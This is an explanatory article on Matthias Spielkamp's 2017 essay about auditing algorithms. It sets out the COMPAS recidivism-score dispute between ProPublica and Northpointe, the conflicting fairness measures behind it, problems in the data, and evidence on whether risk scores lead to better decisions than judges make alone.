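# Matthias Spielkamp's 2017 essay "Inspecting Algorithms for Bias"

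## What Spielkamp argued and how the essay was received

*Inspecting Algorithms for Bias* is an essay by the journalist Matthias Spielkamp about software that helps courts, banks and employers make decisions about people. It appeared in MIT Technology Review on 12 June 2017. Spielkamp's main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant in the United States is to commit another crime. A year earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS was biased against black people, and the company behind the program had rejected the finding. Spielkamp argued that both could be right, because they had measured fairness in different ways. He wanted lawmakers, courts and an informed public to choose which kind of fairness such programs should prioritise.

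Spielkamp is co-founder and executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit advocacy group in Berlin. He holds master's degrees in journalism and philosophy, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page. In the book chapter *AlgorithmWatch* (2017), he traces the group to a debate that began in early 2015 among a small international circle of journalists. A paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos prompted the debate. It discussed how reporters can investigate "black boxes", systems whose workings outsiders cannot see. A journalist, a data journalist, a data scientist and a philosopher then began looking for ways to draw European attention to the subject, and their effort led to AlgorithmWatch.

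The group set out its position in *The ADM Manifesto*, which is barely a page long. The manifesto says that ADM is never neutral and carries both "enormous dangers" and "enormous promise", that whoever creates such a system is responsible for its results, and that democratic societies have a duty to make it intelligible. There, ADM stands for "algorithmic decision making" and means a process in which people design a way to gather data, gather the data, design algorithms to analyse and interpret them, and let the system act automatically on the outcome. In the essay, ADM stands for "automated decision-making", and Spielkamp uses the term more loosely, for data analysis that makes or merely guides a decision about someone. COMPAS fits only the looser sense, since a judge or an officer acts on its output.

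### COMPAS and the ProPublica investigation

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It was made by Northpointe, now called Equivant, a company that the statistics professor Tim Brennan and the corrections official Dave Wells founded in 1989. The program uses the answers to 137 questions, none of them about race. Defendants answer some of the questions, and the other answers come from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how often the defendant got into fights at school, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal".

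The program uses the answers to calculate risk scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the program labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that the score for violent crime comes from a formula that multiplies inputs such as age by fixed weights. It quotes Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the approach as "an objective method of estimating the likelihood of reoffending". In 2016 Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, including its use of education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as trade secrets.

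Officials use the scores at many points between arrest and parole. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, began using COMPAS in 2008 instead of building another jail, hoping to identify defendants whom judges could safely release before trial. Broward does not use the scores in sentencing, but judges in Wisconsin, which introduced the program across its prison system in 2012, have cited them when passing sentence.

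A Wisconsin case illustrates how much a COMPAS score can affect a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail as part of a plea deal. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. Babler then reduced the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS, which suggests the scores had added about six months.

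ProPublica published its investigation, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), on 23 May 2016. It began with two people arrested for thefts of about $80 each. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. His score was 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

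Borden is a false positive, a person whom the program labelled higher risk but who did not reoffend. Prater is a false negative, a person labelled lower risk who did. Every prediction method produces some of both errors. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would have done nothing wrong, and a false negative may free someone who goes on to hurt a stranger.

To find out whether the two cases were typical, ProPublica obtained Broward County's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out, the reporters treated a new arrest within two years as reoffending and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The program's predictions came true at roughly the same rate for black and white defendants. Its mistakes ran in opposite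 directions:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 47.7% | 28.0% |

Spielkamp starts from these findings and reports them correctly, apart from one imprecision about the sample size. He gives it as more than 10,000 people, the figure ProPublica uses for the project as a whole, but the error rates come from a smaller set of 7,214 defendants with two full years of records. The difference doesn't affect his argument.

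### The argument of the essay

After setting out the accusation, Spielkamp describes a convict in Wisconsin who was then challenging the use of COMPAS at his sentencing because he could not see how it worked. Outside the courts, similar systems sort job applicants by online personality tests and help decide who gets a mortgage or a cheap phone contract. Spielkamp nevertheless writes that using risk assessment is "not necessarily a bad idea", because people left to themselves decide so inconsistently that they need checking too. He cites a study in which parole decisions appeared to depend on whether the judges had just eaten. He suggests that data analysis could reveal such lapses and help correct them.

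Spielkamp cautions that although an automated system can be fairer than a person, a given one may not be, and outsiders often cannot know. Companies keep the workings secret, and some of a system's assumptions are unclear even to its designers. ProPublica's reporters measured how often the scores were wrong, and for whom, without seeing the formula. But they were working in a state with strong open-records laws. They also had no figures on how Broward's judges would have done without the scores, so Spielkamp's doubt about whether outsiders can compare the software with people still holds.

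The essay centres on the COMPAS dispute. Northpointe and three criminal-justice researchers, Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel, replied to ProPublica that its reporters had misread the data. To find out who was right, Spielkamp asked Krishna Gummadi, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken who studies fairness in algorithms. Gummadi said they all were. ProPublica had compared the rates of false positives and false negatives between the races. Northpointe had compared the positive predictive value, which is the share of people labelled higher risk who did reoffend, and had found it similar for both. Spielkamp adds that because the recorded rates of reoffending differ between black and white defendants, a program can easily look fair by Northpointe's measure and unfair by ProPublica's.

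Spielkamp uses the image of a dial to explain why a designer cannot simply remove the errors. Turning it one way catches more of the people who will reoffend but also flags more who will not, and turning it the other way does the reverse. On the COMPAS scale, the dial's setting is the score at which an official starts to worry. An official who worries only from 8 upwards will wrongly suspect fewer people than one who worries from 5, but will miss more of those who reoffend.

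From this Spielkamp quickly draws his main conclusion, that "the broader society" should decide what such algorithms prioritise. A fuller version of the argument is that a county can use statistics to work out how many people it will wrongly detain and how many later offenders it will release at each setting of the algorithm, but not how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented crime. If the software's maker chooses the setting, it makes that judgment, perhaps without noticing. Spielkamp asks whether the public mainly wants to take as few chances as possible with people who might skip bail or reoffend, and what it would give up for justice and for less social harm from imprisonment. Legislatures and courts exist to answer such questions, and a software company has no special standing to settle them.

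The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because "society" is a broad term. Spielkamp groups lawmakers, courts and an informed public together without saying which should prevail when they disagree, or whether neighbouring counties may choose different settings.

Spielkamp then concedes that any algorithm will have biases however it is adjusted, since it predicts from general statistics and not from a person's own situation. He is using the word differently from ProPublica, which had used "biased" for a difference in how the scores treated two races. Spielkamp means that the algorithm scores an individual on other people's records, which would be true even if every race had identical error rates. Zilly made the same complaint about his own score, which he said took no account of his religious conversion or his efforts to stop using drugs, and better calibration would not address that complaint.

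Even so, Spielkamp thinks that such systems can guide people to wiser and fairer decisions than they tend to make alone. He supports this with New York's stop-and-frisk policing, in which officers stopped millions of people, most of whom had done nothing wrong, and with a remark by Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel that risk assessment offers a chance to "unwind mass incarceration in a scientific way". His two examples of bad human decisions don't show that people decide better with risk scores.

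Spielkamp spends most of the last part of the essay asking how much transparency democratic societies should expect, whether they need new regulations so that someone can properly inspect the software, and who will answer for an algorithm that does not reflect the values the public has chosen. He is firm that democracies need more oversight than they have, but he only raises questions about its form. Despite its title, the essay contains no audit procedure. Spielkamp does not say who would examine a system, what records the examiner could demand, which measure of fairness would apply or what should happen to a program that fails. AlgorithmWatch had gone a little further in its manifesto, where it calls for a mix of technologies, regulation and "suitable oversight institutions". It also holds creators responsible and adds that the designer is not the only creator. On that view, a sheriff who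 buys a program and decides how to use it would presumably share the blame for its results.

### A watchdog's defence of the technology

Spielkamp writes that AlgorithmWatch takes a different view from many other critics "because our fear is that the technology could be demonized undeservedly". This is an unusual worry for the head of a group set up to watch algorithms, but the coverage that summer gives some idea of what he had in mind. Five weeks after the essay, O'Neil (2017), in *How can we stop algorithms telling lies?*, wrote that "lots of algorithms go bad unintentionally" and that some are "made to be criminal". The New Republic ran an article headlined *Turns Out Algorithms Are Racist*, although the article itself was calmer and made light of a recent scare about two Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented a language.

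Spielkamp is closer to the critics than he may appear. ProPublica's reporters had themselves acknowledged the appeal of risk scores, writing that if computers could accurately predict who would commit new crimes, the justice system could be fairer and more selective about whom it locks up. Spielkamp also shares their complaint about secrecy. He adds that if public anger drives out a tool that would have sent fewer people to prison, the people imprisoned as a result are also victims of a mistake, and newspapers are unlikely to find them. The essay offers little evidence on whether COMPAS or any similar program is such a tool.

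### Reception

The essay drew little documented response, the most visible being a link in the magazine that published it. On 12 July 2017, in *Biased Algorithms Are Everywhere, and No One Seems to Care*, Knight (2017) reported on the launch of AI Now, an initiative that a group of researchers had started with the American Civil Liberties Union to identify algorithmic bias. Knight warned that unchecked bias could hurt poorer communities and minorities, and that the eventual outcry "might also stymie the progress of an incredibly useful technology". The link to Spielkamp's essay comes at the end of the sentence about the outcry. Knight used the essay to support the fear of a backlash and did not take up its argument about measures of fairness. A link between two articles in the same magazine is weak evidence of influence.

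The Living Library, a website that collects writing on governance and technology, ran a long excerpt without comment. Its editors kept Gummadi's verdict and the closing questions but cut the passage about demonisation and the examples of human inconsistency. Anyone who read only the excerpt would therefore have taken Spielkamp for a more conventional critic than he is.

The essay also has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. It is report 701, one of 21 filed under the COMPAS incident. According to the incident's title, the algorithm "reportedly performs poorly" at predicting reoffending. The placement is odd, because Spielkamp thought the truth about COMPAS was "more complicated" than ProPublica's findings suggested. The listing records that the essay discusses COMPAS and implies no judgment of its argument.

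There is no known published reply to Spielkamp from scholars or from Northpointe. The far larger literature on COMPAS does not count as a reply, because the dispute began before he wrote. He was reporting objections that Northpointe and the three researchers had already made to ProPublica. The case is still used in teaching. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, from October 2026, presents it to students as a dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

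## Why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS

ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite verdicts on COMPAS from the same records. ProPublica sorted Broward County's black and white defendants by the label the program gave them and by whether they reoffended within two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled lower risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
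| Labelled higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Labelled lower risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Labelled higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 805 higher risk, a false positive rate (FPR) of 44.8%. For white defendants, the rate was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders labelled lower risk, was 28.0% for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 47.7% for white defendants (461 of 966).

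Northpointe's preferred measure was the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants labelled higher risk who reoffended. It was 63% for black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). The base rates, which count all defendants in each group, were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

### The case for each side

ProPublica focused on defendants who did not go on to commit another crime. In Broward County, black defendants in this group were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labeled higher risk. When Northpointe objected to the comparison, ProPublica quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who said that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's. The law professor Danielle Citron added that due process exists to prevent false accusations. In her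 view, courts should worry most about wrongly labeling people higher risk, the error that affected black defendants more.

The measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confuses them in its reply. It describes the 45% and 23% as shares of "higher risk" defendants whom the program had misclassified, but they are the shares of people who did not reoffend whom the program had labelled higher risk. Among defendants labelled higher risk, the label was wrong for 37% of black people and 41% of white people, so the comparison ProPublica described would have favoured black defendants.

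Northpointe's best argument is that a judge cannot use the false positive rate, because nobody knows who will reoffend when the judge reads a score. The judge has only the label, which ought to mean the same thing for every defendant. If "higher risk" meant a 60% chance of reoffending for white defendants and 30% for black defendants, a judge who took the label at face value would treat black defendants too harshly. In Broward, it meant 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants. Northpointe, under its new name, equivant, objects in *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica chose statistics that ignore the difference in base rates.

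ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denies this. In a regression that controlled for later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. ProPublica also calculated likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders labelled higher risk by the share of non-reoffenders with that label. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one, but its own table shows the reverse. The ratios show that the label was more informative about white defendants, raising the estimate of their risk by more, from a lower starting point.

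The most detailed criticism of ProPublica's method came in September 2016 from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. They then reanalysed 5,278 of ProPublica's cases using the full ten-point scale. Once they accounted for a defendant's score, race did not significantly improve the prediction. Among white defendants, a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not 69% of the time, compared with 70% among black defendants. This is better evidence for Northpointe than the PPVs alone, because it does not depend on where anyone draws the line between lower and higher risk. Reoffending rates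 were less similar for violent crime, where 47% of black defendants and 38% of white defendants in the top category reoffended.

Some of their other objections are weaker. They complained that ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial, although Northpointe developed the scales for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using the scores before trial, so that complaint is about the county's use of them. They also objected that ProPublica had merged medium and high scores, and recalculated the error rates counting only high scores as a warning. False positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which makes the gap smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. They had a stronger case when they criticised ProPublica for treating a racial difference as meaningful although it narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance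 in a sample of more than 10,000 people, but ProPublica's main finding does not depend on that result.

Flores and his colleagues added that COMPAS estimates probabilities and does not predict that a particular person will reoffend, so it makes no sense to count its "false" predictions. That describes the software fairly, but a judge has to turn a probability such as 56% into a yes-or-no decision about release.

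### Gummadi's reconciliation

Krishna Gummadi, who told Spielkamp that all of them were right, had already worked on the problem. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote in October 2016, proposed the term "disparate mistreatment" for a system that makes mistakes at different rates for different groups. It described two ways to calculate those rates, both of which test for the same kind of unfairness. ProPublica divided the mistakes by the number of people who did or did not reoffend, while Northpointe looked at mistakes as a share of the people who received a given label.

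The paper is less even-handed than the remark in the essay. It suggests that a system used before trial might need only equal false positive rates, since it may be worse to jail an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. For loans, equal false negative rates might matter more, so that creditworthy people in one group are not refused more often than those in another. Gummadi's reconciliation is now standard teaching. The Stanford MS&E 125 course text, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, says that both claims "were correct on the same data".

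Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the mathematical reason for the conflict. Writing p for the base rate, she showed that the measures always obey one equation:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

It follows from counting. The program correctly labels a share (1−FNR) of reoffenders as higher risk. For every correct higher-risk label, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of these wrong labels divided by the number of people who did not reoffend. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders is p/(1−p).

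An invented example shows what this means in practice. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants and a program that knows each person's risk exactly. Everyone has either a 60% chance of reoffending, and gets the higher-risk label, or a 20% chance, and gets the lower-risk one. The groups differ only in how many people are at each level:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk | 500, of whom 300 reoffend | 200, of whom 120 reoffend |
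| Labelled lower risk | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 800, of whom 160 reoffend |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% (200 of 600) | 11% (80 of 720) |
| False negative rate | 25% (100 of 400) | 57% (160 of 280) |

Each label is equally reliable in both groups, yet the error rates differ in the same directions as ProPublica's. If the maker improved the program so that it missed only 25% of reoffenders in Group B as well, it would catch 210 of the 280. With a PPV of 60%, it would also wrongly label 140 of the 720 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 19%, still well below Group A's 33%. When two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the only part of the equation that can differ is p/(1−p), so unequal base rates must produce unequal false positive rates. The exception is a program whose higher-risk label is never wrong, as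 with perfect prediction.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, without a cutoff between lower and higher risk. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who do not. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or all groups reoffend at the same overall rate. Kleinberg had initially hoped to repair COMPAS, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

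"Inevitable" is a little too strong for the gap in Broward County, because the equation guarantees some imbalance but not its size. If COMPAS had missed 37% of reoffenders of each race, the actual base rates and PPVs would have given false positive rates of about 39% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, instead of 45% and 23%.

### The statistics in the essay

"Inspecting Algorithms for Bias" understates this result. It says that because the races have different recidivism rates, it is "mathematically likely" that positive predictive values (PPVs) will be similar while false negative rates are not. Similar PPVs result from how the designer builds the program, not from different recidivism rates. But once the PPVs are equal, the false positive rate or the false negative rate must differ between the races. The essay's sentence mentions only false negatives, but the difference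 could be in false positives alone.

Spielkamp also writes that raising the number of true positives is a way to improve PPV. That works only if false positives grow by a smaller proportion. In the figures from Flores and colleagues, lowering the cut-off from 8 to 5 raised the number of white reoffenders correctly labelled from 162 to 414, but it also raised the number of white defendants wrongly labelled from 61 to 282, so PPV fell from 73% to 59%. Spielkamp could have avoided this mistake, because he had just explained, correctly, that catching more reoffenders tends to produce more false positives.

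Spielkamp's use of "bias" for any prediction from general statistics causes a different problem, because leaving one of those statistics out is sometimes unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that women in Broward with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would therefore have been too hard on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it. Taking account of the defendant's sex would make the scores fairer, even though it means generalising more.

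### Problems with the data

ProPublica calculated its error rates from 7,214 defendants who were supposed to have two full years of records, but Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that 998 of them did not. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could not have followed anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for two years. It correctly dropped those people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did, so the sample had too many reoffenders.

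Removing the 998 reoffenders lowers the base rate from 51% to 43% for black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The PPV falls from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so about half of the white defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend. The false positive rates stay the same, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds despite its mistake, but the figures Northpointe relies on get worse. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and his colleagues noticed the error when they reanalysed the data.

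One of ProPublica's supporting arguments fails under Barenstein's corrected figures. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica said that COMPAS overestimated how many black defendants would reoffend, labelling 59% higher risk when 51% reoffended, and underestimated how many white defendants would, labelling 35% higher risk when 39% reoffended. The corrected figures imply that COMPAS labelled about 32% of white defendants higher risk and that 30% reoffended, so it did not underestimate their reoffending. They also make the overestimate for black defendants larger.

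A harder problem is that everyone in the dispute measured new arrests rather than reoffending itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use. If white offenders in Broward were more likely to escape arrest, some of the white "false positives" had committed new crimes. The high-risk label would then have been right for more than 59% of the white defendants who received it, and the similar PPVs Northpointe relied on could hide a real difference. ProPublica's error rates would change too. Zafar and colleagues had recommended comparing error rates when there is reliable information about what people actually did, which arrest records do not fully provide.

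Arrests for violent crime are thought to be less distorted by policing than arrests for minor offences. ProPublica found a wide gap for violent crime too, with false positive rates of 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Uneven enforcement of minor offences is therefore unlikely to explain the whole disparity.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Gummadi's verdict settles the arithmetic, but not whether COMPAS was biased, as ProPublica claimed and Northpointe denied. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the error rates cannot be used to decide this. In the invented example above, the program treats any two people with the same risk identically, yet Group A has three times the false positive rate of Group B. This happens because more of Group A's members are above the line, and some people above any line will turn out to be harmless. Statisticians call this the problem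 of infra-marginality. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 11%, the program would have to give the higher-risk label to only about 167 of the 500 people with a 60% risk. The other 333 would go free while people in Group B with the same risk stayed in jail.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. The cut-off depends on how much harm detention does compared with the crime it prevents. If the crime does twice as much harm as detaining someone, the cut-off is a 50% risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He objects that people who speak of a "tradeoff" between the two measures assume that both capture something important.

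Corbett-Davies and Goel think Northpointe's measure is inadequate too. They describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants. The bank ignores income and credit history and scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If everyone in a neighbourhood defaults at the same rate whatever their race, the scores are equally accurate for all races and pass Northpointe's test, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people because of where they live.

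In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends the moral importance of error rates. She argues that equal accuracy bears on what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about what the official does. She considers unequal error rates a reason to suspect unfairness, not proof of it. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro makes a similar point about who suffers from poor predictions. He told ProPublica that if the errors are unequal, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

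Chouldechova calculated how the gap in false positive rates could affect sentences. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference between the races among people who will not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the gap. At Broward's rates, a label that added twelve months would add about two and a half months more, on average, to the sentences of black defendants who never reoffended than to those of white defendants who never did. She found that the gap persisted even among people charged with misdemeanours who had few previous arrests. But her calculation assumes that the label leads to punishment. If it leads to drug treatment or help finding work, the same gap could benefit black defendants, and it would be odd to call the program biased against them.

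She also tried changing how officials would interpret the scores, so that the labels were wrong equally often for black and white defendants. The share of correct higher-risk labels stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the label would be stronger evidence of risk for a black defendant than for a white one. Corbett-Davies and Goel would object that some people with the same risk now get different labels because of their race. Their opponents can answer that people who would do no harm now face the same chance of a wrong label, whatever their race. The two sides disagree about whether fairness requires treating alike people with the same predicted risk or people who would go on to behave the same way, and further analysis of the Broward data will not settle that.

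Recent research suggests that people's judgments of fairness depend on why they think the groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to judge imaginary programs for detecting cancer in two racial groups. When separate programs for each group were equally accurate, or when participants had no information about the separate programs' accuracy, they preferred a combined program that was equally accurate for both groups. When the separate programs differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the combined program to keep the difference. They were less tolerant of a gap when they blamed it on poor data collection than when they attributed it to a harder task.

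The study was small, many of its participants came from university mailing lists and data-science groups, and being wrongly jailed is very different from a missed diagnosis. Still, it suggests that not everyone equates fairness with equal error rates. If people think about COMPAS in the same way, their view of its error rates will depend on whether they believe Broward's arrest figures reflect differences in crime or in policing, and they cannot determine which from ProPublica's data.

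## Whether risk scores lead to fairer decisions than judges make alone

Spielkamp claims in MIT Technology Review that well-designed systems can guide "wiser and fairer" decisions. That claim depends on a comparison with judges working alone, which the error rates from Broward County cannot provide.

Flores and his colleagues hoped that scores would help reduce mass incarceration. They presumably thought that judges jail too many defendants as a precaution because they cannot tell which ones are dangerous. Developers still have the same hope. FAIR-PReSONS's *Socio-technical AI and the Reform of Recidivism Prediction* describes a tool, built with data from Greece, Portugal and Bulgaria, that should help judges "distinguish lower-risk individuals who may not need custody".

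Critics reply that scores based on past policing and punishment repeat the inequalities in those practices. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, argues that a number calculated from arrest records makes unequal treatment look objective. He also objects to blaming that treatment on the lapses of individual judges, because this makes an emotionless machine look like the solution and draws attention away from the institutions.

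Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, describes a feedback loop. A prison sentence can make a later conviction more likely, the conviction raises the person's next risk score, and the higher score makes another prison sentence more likely. In court records from Philadelphia, he found evidence that incarceration leads to further convictions, after controlling for the usual risk factors. This falls short of proof, because judges may have noticed dangers that the records omit. Laufer also points out that risk scores have not always been meant to make sentencing more lenient. In 1982 the criminologists Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse proposed using statistical evidence to identify the most dangerous offenders and confine them, which they called selective incapacitation.

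The critics have a good case about what the scores measure, but a judge without a score reads the same criminal record, which still reflects the effects of past policing. A court also needs to know how well judges use that record on their own, and Spielkamp gave two examples of people deciding badly.

### The parole study

The first example was a study of Israeli parole boards, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It covered 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each and stopped twice to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each meal, but almost none by the end of each session. Danziger and colleagues suggested that deciding case after case tired the judges, so they chose the easier answer,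 which was to refuse.

The pattern is evidence of tired judges only if the cases heard late in a session were as strong as the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case, and the cases came up in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, previous imprisonment, time served and access to a rehabilitation programme.

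Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this account the same year, after interviewing people involved in the hearings. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) recounts that they learned the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the meal break still predicted the rulings after they accounted for legal representation. They did not report the size of the remaining effect, and they had data on which prison the cases came from for only five of the 50 days.

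Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If the judge avoids starting cases that look likely to run into the break, sessions tend to end with refusals, because with five minutes left only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. The postponed cases open the next session and raise the success rate after the meal. When Glöckner simulated such a judge, the success rate fell about as steeply as it did in the real data.

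His explanation assumes that the judge guesses roughly how long the next case will take. Without that assumption, he could reproduce only a drop of about 15%, and part of that drop came from the way Danziger and colleagues had trimmed their data. But mental depletion, their own explanation, may be too weak to account for the decline they reported. That decline is more than twice the size that psychologists conventionally call large, while an experiment on depletion repeated in 23 laboratories found almost no effect.

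Hunger may still have some influence on judges, but the study is a poor basis for policy, and both sets of objections were published before Spielkamp's essay. Even a real effect would be weak evidence for risk scores, because a score estimates what a prisoner will do without using any information about when the judge last ate. Danziger and colleagues found their pattern by analysing the boards' own rulings, which is closer than risk scoring to Spielkamp's suggestion that a system could "discover such inconsistencies". A board that found this pattern could take more breaks without adopting risk scores.

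### Stop-and-frisk

Spielkamp's other example comes from policing. Between January 2004 and June 2012, New York police made 4.4 million stops under a programme that allowed officers to detain, question and search people on the street. A New York Times editorial he quotes reported that 88% of the stops led to no further action. In about 83% of cases, the person stopped was black or Hispanic, although the two groups made up just over half of the population.

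The 88% is strong evidence that the officers' suspicions were usually wrong. The 83% is weaker evidence of bias, because it compares the people stopped with the whole population rather than with the people who gave officers grounds for suspicion. A better test would be whether stops of black and Hispanic people turned up weapons less often than stops of white people. Neither figure compares the officers with a risk score.

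The example also supports the critics. If 88% of stops led to no further action, the other 12%, about 530,000 stops, did. Officers had chosen whom to stop in this lopsided way, and any arrests that resulted went into the criminal records that a later risk score would use.

### Whether scores predict better than judges

Comparing risk scores with judges' decisions is hard because courts learn how defendants behave after release only if judges release them. When a judge jails someone whose score was low enough for release, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved.

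Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had helped prove that the fairness conditions conflict, worked around this problem with three colleagues in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They chose bail cases, in which the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. The court assigned cases at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what many of those jailed by strict judges would have done.

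The researchers then simulated releases based on a machine-learning algorithm. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, reports that the algorithm could have cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. In either case, it could also have reduced racial disparities.

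The judges made consistent mistakes. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people who faced minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people who faced serious ones. Strict judges jailed extra people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

This is the best evidence for Spielkamp's claim and for the hope of reducing jail populations, but it assumes that judges would always follow the algorithm. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with looser assumptions about judges' goals. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges, but letting it decide every case was better only under some ways of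 weighing crime against detention.

The evidence for COMPAS is less impressive. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of Broward defendants and asked who would reoffend. The participants' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design inflated the participants' accuracy, because they learned at once whether each answer was correct. People did considerably worse in later experiments that withheld this feedback. The participants also saw only a few relevant facts, without the police reports and victim statements that can distract a judge. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that COMPAS needs 137 questions, but it is weak evidence of how well judges perform.

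The first randomised trial of risk scores in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool designed by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the trial ran for two and a half years, and judges received the assessment for half of the eligible defendants.

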